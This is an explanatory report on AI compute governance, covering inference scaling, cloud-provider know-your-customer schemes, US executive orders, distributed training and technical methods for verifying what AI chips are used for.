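A model spends roughly the same computation on every token. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it does more computation, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique worked poorly with earlier models and that reinforcement learning made it much more effective.

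Another method is to let the model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But the correct attempt still has to be identified. Automatic tests can often do this for software, but nothing comparable exists for essays. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the gains depend on the task and on the method of searching or checking.

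Agents combine the two. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, so it can run a program, read the error message and try again, sometimes for millions of tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, measured how much this helps by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per question, while evaluators typically allow about 64,000. When a transcript grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, with feedback on whether each was correct in one condition and no feedback in the other.

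Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the FrontierMath math problems and a test of command-line work kept rising well past the usual compute budgets. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small budget may understate a new model's ability more than an old one's. Separate attempts helped most with plain questions and least with tasks where the model changes files or programs as it works.

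The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Telling a model whether it is right also makes it look more capable than it would be on an unsolved problem, where nobody can give that feedback. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined user might get better results from the same models.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and finds that all of them keep improving, but that at larger budgets each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The comparison uses Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. Making ten times as many independent attempts corresponds to a gain of 400 Elo points, because the odds are 10 to 1 that the larger batch contains the best result. Making a single session ten times longer eventually gains less than that, so beyond some point starting several separate sessions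 is more efficient than continuing one.

### Ord's argument: more compute in deployment

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025, after reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. He argued that if developers put their extra compute into inference instead, the consequences would depend on whether they use it to serve customers' requests or to train new models. In October he published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which softened several claims.

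Ord starts from an exchange rate. Ten times as much compute per answer often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8), or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. Over so many orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on the exponent, since 0.5 would give 10²⁶ and 1.0 would give 10²⁸. Many techniques also stop helping after a few orders of magnitude of extra compute, so the rule is a rough guide and doesn't show that any particular model could benefit from 10,000 times as much.

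If the rule holds even approximately, training-compute thresholds miss some capable systems. In February Ord thought this could make the approach unworkable. By October he thought it only complicated the approach, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable ones would probably still be above the thresholds. He considers a lower threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for models specially trained to use more inference compute, but this would make the thresholds less clear, and clarity is their main merit.

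Heavier inference also slows the initial impact of a new model. The cluster in the earlier GPT-3 example could in principle run 34,000 copies of the model it had just trained. If each task needs 100 times as many tokens, the same chips can do only as much work as 340 copies would have done. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers time to study the systems and policymakers time to see them demonstrated.

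Ord argues that protecting a model's weights becomes somewhat less valuable because a thief who wants to use the model widely must still pay for inference. Open-weight models matter less for the same reason. He makes an exception for someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon, because more models could reach the necessary level with more inference. Goemans and colleagues give this exception more emphasis. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If rivals can cancel a model's lead by doubling their token use, that lead gives little protection against a user with one harmful question.

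### Ord's argument: more compute in training

A developer can instead use inference to make its next model better. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In a more ambitious version, the developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it performs above its normal level, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra compute, and then repeats both steps.

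AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. With search, its final version reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, so training had transferred much of the benefit of searching into the model. Good play is easy to tell from bad in Go because each game has a clear winner. Mathematics and programming share this advantage to some extent, but most other work does not. Ord was unsure whether the method would carry over to language models, and in October 2025 he noted that no developer had yet shown that it does. He cited Grok 4, which seemed to gain little from roughly 10²⁶ FLOP of later training, though he called that evidence inconclusive.

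Training-compute thresholds work better in this case because inference during training counts towards the total. Ord thinks the weak point is when oversight happens. A company could improve its best model many times before releasing it, and rules that apply at release would leave governments unaware of its progress. He therefore wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and their near-term plans for improving them.

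### Whether total chip stocks matter more

Ord expects know-your-customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective, since inference can run on many smaller clusters in different places. There is a good argument against this for export controls. Anyone can copy a trained model, but generating each answer still requires chips. If performance depends mostly on the compute used per answer, a country's total stock of chips limits what it can do with AI, even if no single cluster is large. Ord himself writes in his report that it matters "more who obtains inference compute" than who has the weights.

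If two countries run the same open-weight model and one has ten times as many chips, the one with more chips can answer ten times as many requests, or answer the same number with ten times the compute each. By Ord's rule, the second option is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Ansari concludes that when developers can substitute inference for training, rules that cover only one stage become less effective, and controls on the hardware that both stages need become more important.

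This argument applies to large-scale use. An agent that processes 100 million tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model above needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the H100 speed and price that Sastry and colleagues used, that is 19 chip-hours, or about $105. Chips run less efficiently when they generate text, so the real cost could be several times higher, but almost anyone could still afford it. A million such runs would take as much compute as training a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Limits on chip stocks could therefore hold back a state that wants to run a million agents, though they would barely affect someone who needs only one.

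### Twenty ways to oversee inference

A regulator who wants to oversee model use directly would need ways to observe and limit it. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy, a companion to one on hardware, rates how close twenty such mechanisms are to practical use.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial basis in use | 15 | Token counts for each request, customer accounts, rate limits, output filters, suspending access |
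| 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Proof that a request ran in a protected part of a chip |
| 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a stated model produced an output |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use for each request |

Ansari began with 27 candidates, kept those supported by both academic work and AI providers' documentation, and merged any that overlapped. The ratings draw on documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as they stood in May 2026. A "commercial basis" means only that some provider already sells or runs the underlying technology, typically for billing or to prevent abuse. For example, reports of a model's test results count as ready, although no provider signs them in a way that would let an outsider detect a false one.

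Ansari then assessed each mechanism against four kinds of people (developers, deployers, users and those who modify models), each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a low-capability user. None is adequate against a state that deploys models itself, and only three offer partial protection, because nearly all the mechanisms depend on a cooperative platform.

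One author, Ansari, assigned all of these ratings. A second rater, an engineer from another field, rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms without seeing Ansari's answers. They agreed on five and differed by one step on two, with the second rater more cautious both times. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each rater used each rating, they would agree on 39 per cent of the items by chance. They agreed on 71 per cent, so the unweighted kappa is (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.53. A weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less than large ones, is 0.74.

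Ansari chose the weighted version in advance but warns that changing one rating would move it by about 0.13. The second rater also worked from Ansari's descriptions, so the check shows that another engineer can apply the scale to those descriptions but is little evidence that they are accurate. Both disagreements were about mechanisms that Ansari had counted as ready, and the stricter ratings would reduce the number of ready mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. Nobody re-rated the results for different adversaries, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's reasoning that a state running a model on its own machines avoids a commercial provider's meters and filters.

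### What a measure would have to count

Tokens are the obvious unit for measuring inference compute, and providers already record them, but the total depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to a model. Each call sends the whole transcript so far, which starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 each time, 500 of them written by the model. The model writes 25,000 tokens in total but receives 2.55 million as input. If the provider stores and reuses its earlier calculations, the model processes only about 100,000 new tokens. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) counts input as well as output because most of the tokens that web agents use are input.

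A measure of inference compute would also have to include hidden reasoning, discarded attempts and any other models that check the answers. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, leave the tokens used by their judging models out of the budgets. To convert tokens into FLOP, a regulator needs to know how many parameters the model uses for each token, and many developers keep this secret. Somebody must also decide where a task begins and ends, since a user can split it across several requests, accounts or providers.

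Ansari compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none imposes duties based on the amount of inference compute. Ansari attributes this to when the rules were written, a time when a few laboratories produced the most capable systems through a few very long training runs. A training run has an identifiable developer and an end date, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. California's law, which Ansari does not cover, also sets its threshold in training compute.

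It is also unclear what an inference threshold would identify. A popular homework assistant would exceed a limit on serving compute within days, and answering a hard mathematics question would exceed a limit on compute per answer. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

The law can still account for inference compute once something else has triggered a duty. Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks. McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report scores across a range of inference budgets. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assess what a user with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, so that they don't have to find the most it could ever do.

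### Inference inside the company

Internal compute is the hardest of the three to measure from outside. Serving customers produces bills and usage records, but when a developer runs its own model on its own chips, there may be no customer or outside provider with a second set of records.

Whether inference compute counts also depends on what it is used for. If a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to have a model write 5 trillion tokens of private training data, the European Commission's rules add that compute to the next model's total. The rules don't count the same amount of compute when the model uses it to write research code and analyse experiments, although this work may improve the next model just as much.

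It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. Ord says the EU's threshold leads to oversight only once a company places the model on the European market. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, who finds that the Act does apply to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari says nobody has worked out what this means for inference in practice.

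An outsider who knows how many chips a company has can at least calculate an upper limit. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If records of customers' use account for 60 per cent of that, about 10²⁴ FLOP a day remains. Ten days of that remaining compute would be enough to train a model at the EU threshold, or to generate 50 trillion tokens for internal use with the 100-billion-parameter model. Both uses take the same total compute, so a regulator would need the company's own job records to tell them apart.

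## Reporting by cloud providers and training spread over several sites

When a developer rents its chips, the compute provider also has records of how many it supplied and for how long, because it bills for them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government treat compute providers somewhat like banks, which must establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones.

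### Knowing the customer

Egan and Heim would apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks only to customers whose total use passes a threshold, initially about the compute used to train GPT-4. The provider would have to identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and keep records. It would also report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models usually need.

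Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest that providers issue warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any customer who reaches it without completing the checks. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 20 million H100 chip-hours at the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume. If the threshold were set at that level, a customer with 20,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after 20 days and reach the threshold after 41, so the provider would have three weeks to finish its checks. The provider would usually know about the order much earlier, because customers have to negotiate orders of this size with sales staff.

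Chip-hours count all the computing a customer does, and Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer could therefore reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when its largest model had taken only 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Treating the total as a single training run would hardly matter for an identity check, but it would be a serious error in enforcing a cap on training.

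The experience of banks suggests that such a scheme needs real penalties. American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The checks are also expensive. By one estimate, preventing financial crime cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less because only a few customers would be above the threshold. That was reasonable in 2023, but if 165 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, as forecast, the threshold would have to rise to cover only a few customers. Egan and Heim want the threshold reviewed regularly, but point out that better algorithms could be a reason to lower it.

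### Securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) includes identity checks in a larger scheme that gives compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect the models and data on their machines. Locks, firewalls and up-to-date software stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer is also careful, but they are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

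As a record-keeper, the provider stores information about who used how much compute. Investigators could consult these records after an accident or crime, and governments could use anonymous totals to see who has access to computing power. This role requires little new work, because providers already keep such records to bill customers and detect fraud.

A verifier has to check claims actively. If a developer says that it used a cluster to train several small models, none of them large enough to report, the provider would compare this with the cluster's activity and refer any inconsistency to the regulator. An enforcer restricts the customer's access, for instance by refusing to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues want to keep these roles distinct. A provider might have to cut off a customer because of information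 from the police, while a regulator might respond to a provider's finding with a fine, without restricting the customer's access.

Heim and colleagues compare the scheme with aviation, where airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. But a compute provider has a much stronger reason than an airline to interpret the rules generously, because cutting off a frontier developer may mean losing one of its largest customers rather than a single fare. They accept that providers would themselves need oversight, including spot checks and perhaps licences.

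### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several companies. They found that providers already collect much of the information a regulator would want, but not the contents of a customer's work.

| Information | Examples | Collected in 2024? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
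| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet address | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | The kind of job and its size |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | By some providers | The same, in more detail |
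| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Which model, data or tests the customer used |

A bill for 20,000 chips over 40 days looks the same whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or spent the time answering users' questions. Measurements of power and network traffic can help distinguish these cases, though researchers have mostly tested this on jobs they ran themselves. A provider may have less detail about customers who rent whole machines and run all the software on them, although it still controls the network.

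This information helps establish how much compute a developer used, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained on a particular dataset or carried out the safety tests it reported. To check that, the provider would need to inspect the customer's code and data, which its contracts normally forbid. Special hardware may eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

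### The American attempt

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the US government three sources of information. Developers had to report their training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained models above 10²⁶ operations.

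Owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed takes about 100,000 H100s, based on the chip's datasheet. Heim and colleagues thought this threshold too high to include every cluster that could train a frontier model. They estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but using the datasheet speed, the figure is about 38,000. By either figure, a cluster could be large enough for a reportable training run but too small for its owner to have to report the cluster.

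The order treated foreign and domestic developers differently because it relied on two laws. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to demand information from American companies. The order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies only during a declared national emergency, for foreign customers. As a result, cloud providers would report on foreign developers, while American developers would report on themselves without independent checks. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on large domestic customers as well.

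In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report large training runs by those customers. The proposal went well beyond the few large customers that Egan and Heim had in mind. Critics said that identifying everyone would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. The government could also have ordered a provider to cut off a foreign customer, but only after a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity, not merely because the customer's next model might be dangerous.

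President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with Executive Order 14148. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mistakenly names Executive Order 14179 as the revoking order. In the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the order that lists 14110 among those revoked is Executive Order 14148. A letter to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives the same number.

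The revocation did not automatically cancel government departments' actions under the old order. It directed two White House officials to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The plan to identify foreign cloud customers also rests on an earlier order, which Trump signed in 2021 and which is not on the list of revoked orders. According to the White House letter, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. The authority for identity checks on foreign customers therefore outlasted Biden's order, but the instruction to report those customers' training runs ended with it.

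*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. This seems too strong, since the rules for providers were still a proposal when Heim and colleagues described them in March 2024. The paper acknowledges that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a customer tried to mislead the provider.

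Members of Congress had meanwhile noticed that Chinese companies could rent chips that export controls prevented them from buying. A bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned support for the remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because renting out chips, unlike selling them, lets a provider cut off access at any time. They preferred to make providers get a licence before supplying large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations.

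The compute thresholds in force in the European Union and California in late 2026 place duties on the companies that develop models. European rules also require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. These reports can help a government find large sites, but they don't identify the sites' customers. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the United States, the European Union and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute totals that developers report.

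### One training run at several sites

Provider records are most useful when a single provider hosts the whole training run. Heim and colleagues largely assumed this in 2024, writing that large AI systems could be trained only on chips in the same place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how this is changing and distinguishes two developments that people often confuse.

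In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5, although neither company has said how far apart the sites were. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central organisation is in charge. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents.

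INTELLECT-1 doesn't quite fit their definition, because they also say no training system had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Somebody still organised the work, so for now a regulator may be able to deal with an organiser even if there is no cloud provider to ask. In the fully decentralised system that some start-ups want to build, contributors' machines would coordinate directly with each other, and the run would continue if any of them dropped out. There would be no single company that could identify its customers or stop the run.

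The large companies use several sites to get enough electricity. The biggest training runs of 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 American households use, and it is hard to get a much larger supply in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an analysis in which 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, act as one 10-gigawatt cluster.

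Distributed training does not necessarily leave a regulator with worse records, because a provider that owns all the sites can combine its data fairly easily. If the sites belong to different providers, each has only part of the record, and someone has to combine the parts to learn how large the run was. Heim and colleagues thought this problem was manageable because so few providers could supply enough compute for a frontier model.

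### How training can work over slow connections

The usual way to share training among groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group has a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The groups then combine their changes so that they all continue from the same model. Traditionally they do this after every training step, which requires extremely fast connections between the groups.

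A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Sending that much data takes 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, a normal speed inside a modern data centre, but 160 seconds over a one-gigabit link, a good speed for an office. If a training step takes a few seconds, chips that wait 160 seconds after each step will be idle nearly all the time.

Low-communication methods let each group train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. If they average once every 500 steps, the 160-second wait adds only about a third of a second per step. Averaging still works because the copies start from the same point and learn from similar data, so they tend to change in similar ways. During the training of INTELLECT-1, the groups averaged their changes once every 38 minutes.

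The drawback of this method is that the copies drift apart between these exchanges. Rahman compares training to walking downhill across a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. If two copies go down neighbouring valleys, their average may be on the hill between them. The problem seems to be smaller for larger models, but using more copies makes it worse.

Researchers described the basic idea in 2019, and a 2023 version called DiLoCo needs much less communication than ordinary training. A 2025 version sends the model in parts while training continues, so chips spend less time waiting. Another, from 2026, tolerates equipment failures and can mix different types of chip. Although these methods reduce communication, matching a frontier model still takes a comparable amount of compute, and usually somewhat more to make up for the drift.

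### Comparison with frontier models

By mid-2025, the largest models that start-ups had trained from scratch over the internet had about 10 billion parameters. Training one of them on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama-3 8B, would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took more than 70 times as much training compute, and Grok 4 more than 500 times as much.

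Rahman also describes Covenant-72B, a 2026 model trained with a low-communication method. To use as much compute as GPT-5, a dense model with 72 billion parameters would have to train on about 150 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Llama-3 8B. The gap in model size has narrowed quickly, but a large gap in compute very probably remains.

Kryś and colleagues report that the start-ups' models also did worse on tests than other models of similar size. They caution that these results are weak evidence of how good such training could become, because the developers mostly wanted to show that it was possible.

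Large companies also have more money and hardware. The most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, while American technology companies are estimated to spend $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. Unpaid volunteers can contribute a lot of equipment. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first such pool to exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, training GPT-5 would take two years, even if every operation were useful. Kryś and colleagues warn that speeds for protein simulation don't carry over directly to AI, and nobody had made a precise estimate of how much computing power volunteers could pool for training.

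They conclude that large companies will probably stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement the start-ups make. Rahman, of MIRI, concludes that distributed training could let developers get around compute rules unless governments add countermeasures, such as tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers.

Decentralised training may also have benefits. Kryś and colleagues suggest that it could let people train a shared model on private records without giving those records to a central company, and that jointly owned models could limit the power of the largest developers. They take no position on whether these benefits outweigh the loss of oversight.

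### What the proposals left open

Any scheme that relies on several providers needs a way for them to compare records. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, though the authorities have previously said that companies may share information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim asked for similar guidance on compute. They also mentioned private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It would work only if both companies identified a customer in the same way, so it depends on thorough and consistent identity checks. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on KYC schemes was moving too slowly.

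Privately owned clusters are harder to oversee, because the customer and the provider are the same company. Anderljung pointed out in 2021 that the heaviest users of compute often own their machines. Egan and Heim said that large companies should perhaps keep records of their own use, but that this needed more research and probably a new legal authority. Heim and colleagues extend their scheme to these companies and acknowledge its obvious weakness, which is that the companies have an incentive to report falsely. A close partnership between a provider and a developer creates a similar incentive. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and limits on such partnerships, but call for more work on how to supervise companies that own their clusters at a reasonable cost.

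A provider abroad may be subject to conflicting laws. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American authorities had trouble getting data that American companies stored overseas, while European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, and that government would share some information with the American government. For other countries, they consider making access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the same oversight. This could persuade more governments to take part, but only while the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.

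The proposals cover a provider's duties in more detail than its liability. Records could help a court trace a harmful model to its developer, and Egan and Heim want meaningful penalties for providers that deliberately ignore the rules. It is less clear whether a provider should be liable when it carries out every required check and its customer still causes serious harm. Liability in such cases may lead providers to refuse customers who are merely unusual, but full protection would give them little reason to look further when something seems wrong. Wrongly reporting or cutting off a customer could also cause large losses, and Heim and colleagues say an enforcement system would need an appeals process.

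## Verifying what chips are used for

Billing records show how many chips a customer used, but not what they were used for. The simplest way to find out is reporting, in which the operator states what it did, but the statement may be false. In monitoring, someone other than the operator collects evidence of what the chips are doing, such as power readings, but the evidence may not be enough to confirm or rule out a suspicion. Verification lets an outsider confirm a specific claim about a computation without learning the operator's secrets, including model weights, training data and code. For example, an outsider could confirm that no model trained in a certain building used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

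### Snapshots, inspections and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The aim is for governments to be highly confident that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden run. The scheme does not apply to consumer devices, and it lets developers keep their models, data and settings confidential.

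In this scheme, software built into the chip occasionally saves a trace of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The trace can be a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal what they are. The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, with enough information about the data, the settings and the intermediate weights to show how the run went.

Later, inspectors pick some chips at random and read the traces. For each trace, the developer has to name the run it came from and produce the transcript. If the transcript is genuine and leads to weights with the same hash, the inspectors know what the chip was doing and can check whether that run followed the rules. A trace that matches no transcript points to an undeclared run. Because transcripts contain trade secrets, the check would have to happen on computers that both sides trust. The scheme also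 depends on governments tracking chips through the supply chain, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, and on trusted hardware to save the traces accurately.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why random sampling suits this job. Suppose a company owns 20,000 H100s and secretly trains a model on 2,000 of them, each of which has saved at least one trace. Inspectors who pick 50 chips at random have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one of the 2,000. If the secret run uses only 200 chips, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and inspectors would need to pick about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. But at the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, a run on 200 chips would take more than five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about 195 days on 2,000 chips. Inspecting a small sample is therefore enough to detect the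 runs that matter most to a compute threshold, so long as the traces are reliable.

### The proof that is still missing

All of this assumes that inspectors can tell a genuine transcript from an invented one, a problem Shavit left unsolved. Shavit treats it as a new variant of an existing problem, proof of learning. A usable proof has to be efficient, meaning that checking a run takes far less computation than the run did, and secure, meaning that a dishonest developer can't make up a transcript that passes.

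The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, this would cost about $520 million at the H100 prices used earlier. Repeating a random 1 per cent of the run would cost $5.2 million but have only a 1 per cent chance of covering any particular stage. Exact repetition is also hard, because the hardware affects the results. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that different GPU models give slightly different results for the same calculation. Inspectors who repeat the work on other chips therefore have to accept small discrepancies, and they would need to know that an invented transcript could not pass by staying within that margin.

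In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature mechanisms, although treaties would need them more than most other mechanisms. It gives 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment, but these figures come from an estimate for new on-chip functions. They are a poor guide to when somebody will find a proof that is both efficient and hard to fake.

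### Recognising training from outside

Shavit also left open how to tell training from other kinds of work, and researchers have some results on this problem. Workload classification relies on differences in how training and inference load a chip. Training includes a backward pass and a weight update, and on a large cluster the chips also stop at regular intervals to share their changes. Inference has no backward pass, and its load varies with user requests.

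Policy papers long relied on a figure from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers trained on this dataset identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. That result applies to cooperative users. In April 2026, the paper reported finding no systematic test against people who disguise their work and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Studies later that year provided some of these tests and rates.

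### Puzzles for a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption, that the operator may have tampered with both the computer and its GPU. The verifier therefore ignores the chip's own readings and sends it puzzles, which the chip takes longer to answer when it is busy with something else.

Some of these puzzles require searching through many possible answers, which a GPU can do in parallel. Others consist of steps that the GPU must do one after another, so the solving times vary much less. A third kind uses the matrix multiplications that AI depends on. The last kind checks whether a block of random data is still in the GPU's own fast memory, which works because fetching the data from elsewhere causes a measurable delay.

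In one experiment, a T4, a fairly small Nvidia GPU, solved search puzzles alone, alongside a small language model, and alongside a larger model that took up about 9 gigabytes of memory. The larger model delayed the answers most. The models were all running inference, so the experiment shows that such puzzles can reveal a busy chip, but not that they can recognise training. Running the puzzles continuously uses a lot of power, so the memory check runs only at random moments. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators and don't claim they would withstand a determined attempt at deception.

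### Reading the chip's own counters

A verifier can get much stronger results if it can trust the chip's readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of the readings contains the customer's data or code. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool that others have proposed makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

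The dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all. Of these, 867 were training runs (nearly half of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the rest.

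The pattern over time was essential for distinguishing training from other work. On one H100 model, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and similar work, and 101 of them had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training. A rule based only on that balance would have mistaken more than a third of the configurations for training.

The classifier was also over 99 per cent accurate on each GPU model when trained only on the other eight. This is encouraging for a regulator who will face new chips, but it probably helped that the classifier had seen many of the same programs on other hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left an ordinary program out of the training data, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. The classifier averaged 92 per cent against disguises it had not seen in training, but fell to 43 per cent in the hardest case, where the operator had studied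 an earlier version of it.

These numbers hold only if nobody can falsify the counters. This is plausible in the cloud setting that Rahman and Tajdari consider, because the customer controls its own programs and the provider controls the machine. An operator who owns the machine could send the regulator false readings, so the method would need trusted hardware in that case. An external power meter might help catch crude falsification. On a desktop computer doing ordinary work, power at the wall socket rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt that the GPU reported.

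The experiments also used only single machines with up to eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, which seems likely, though they haven't tested it.

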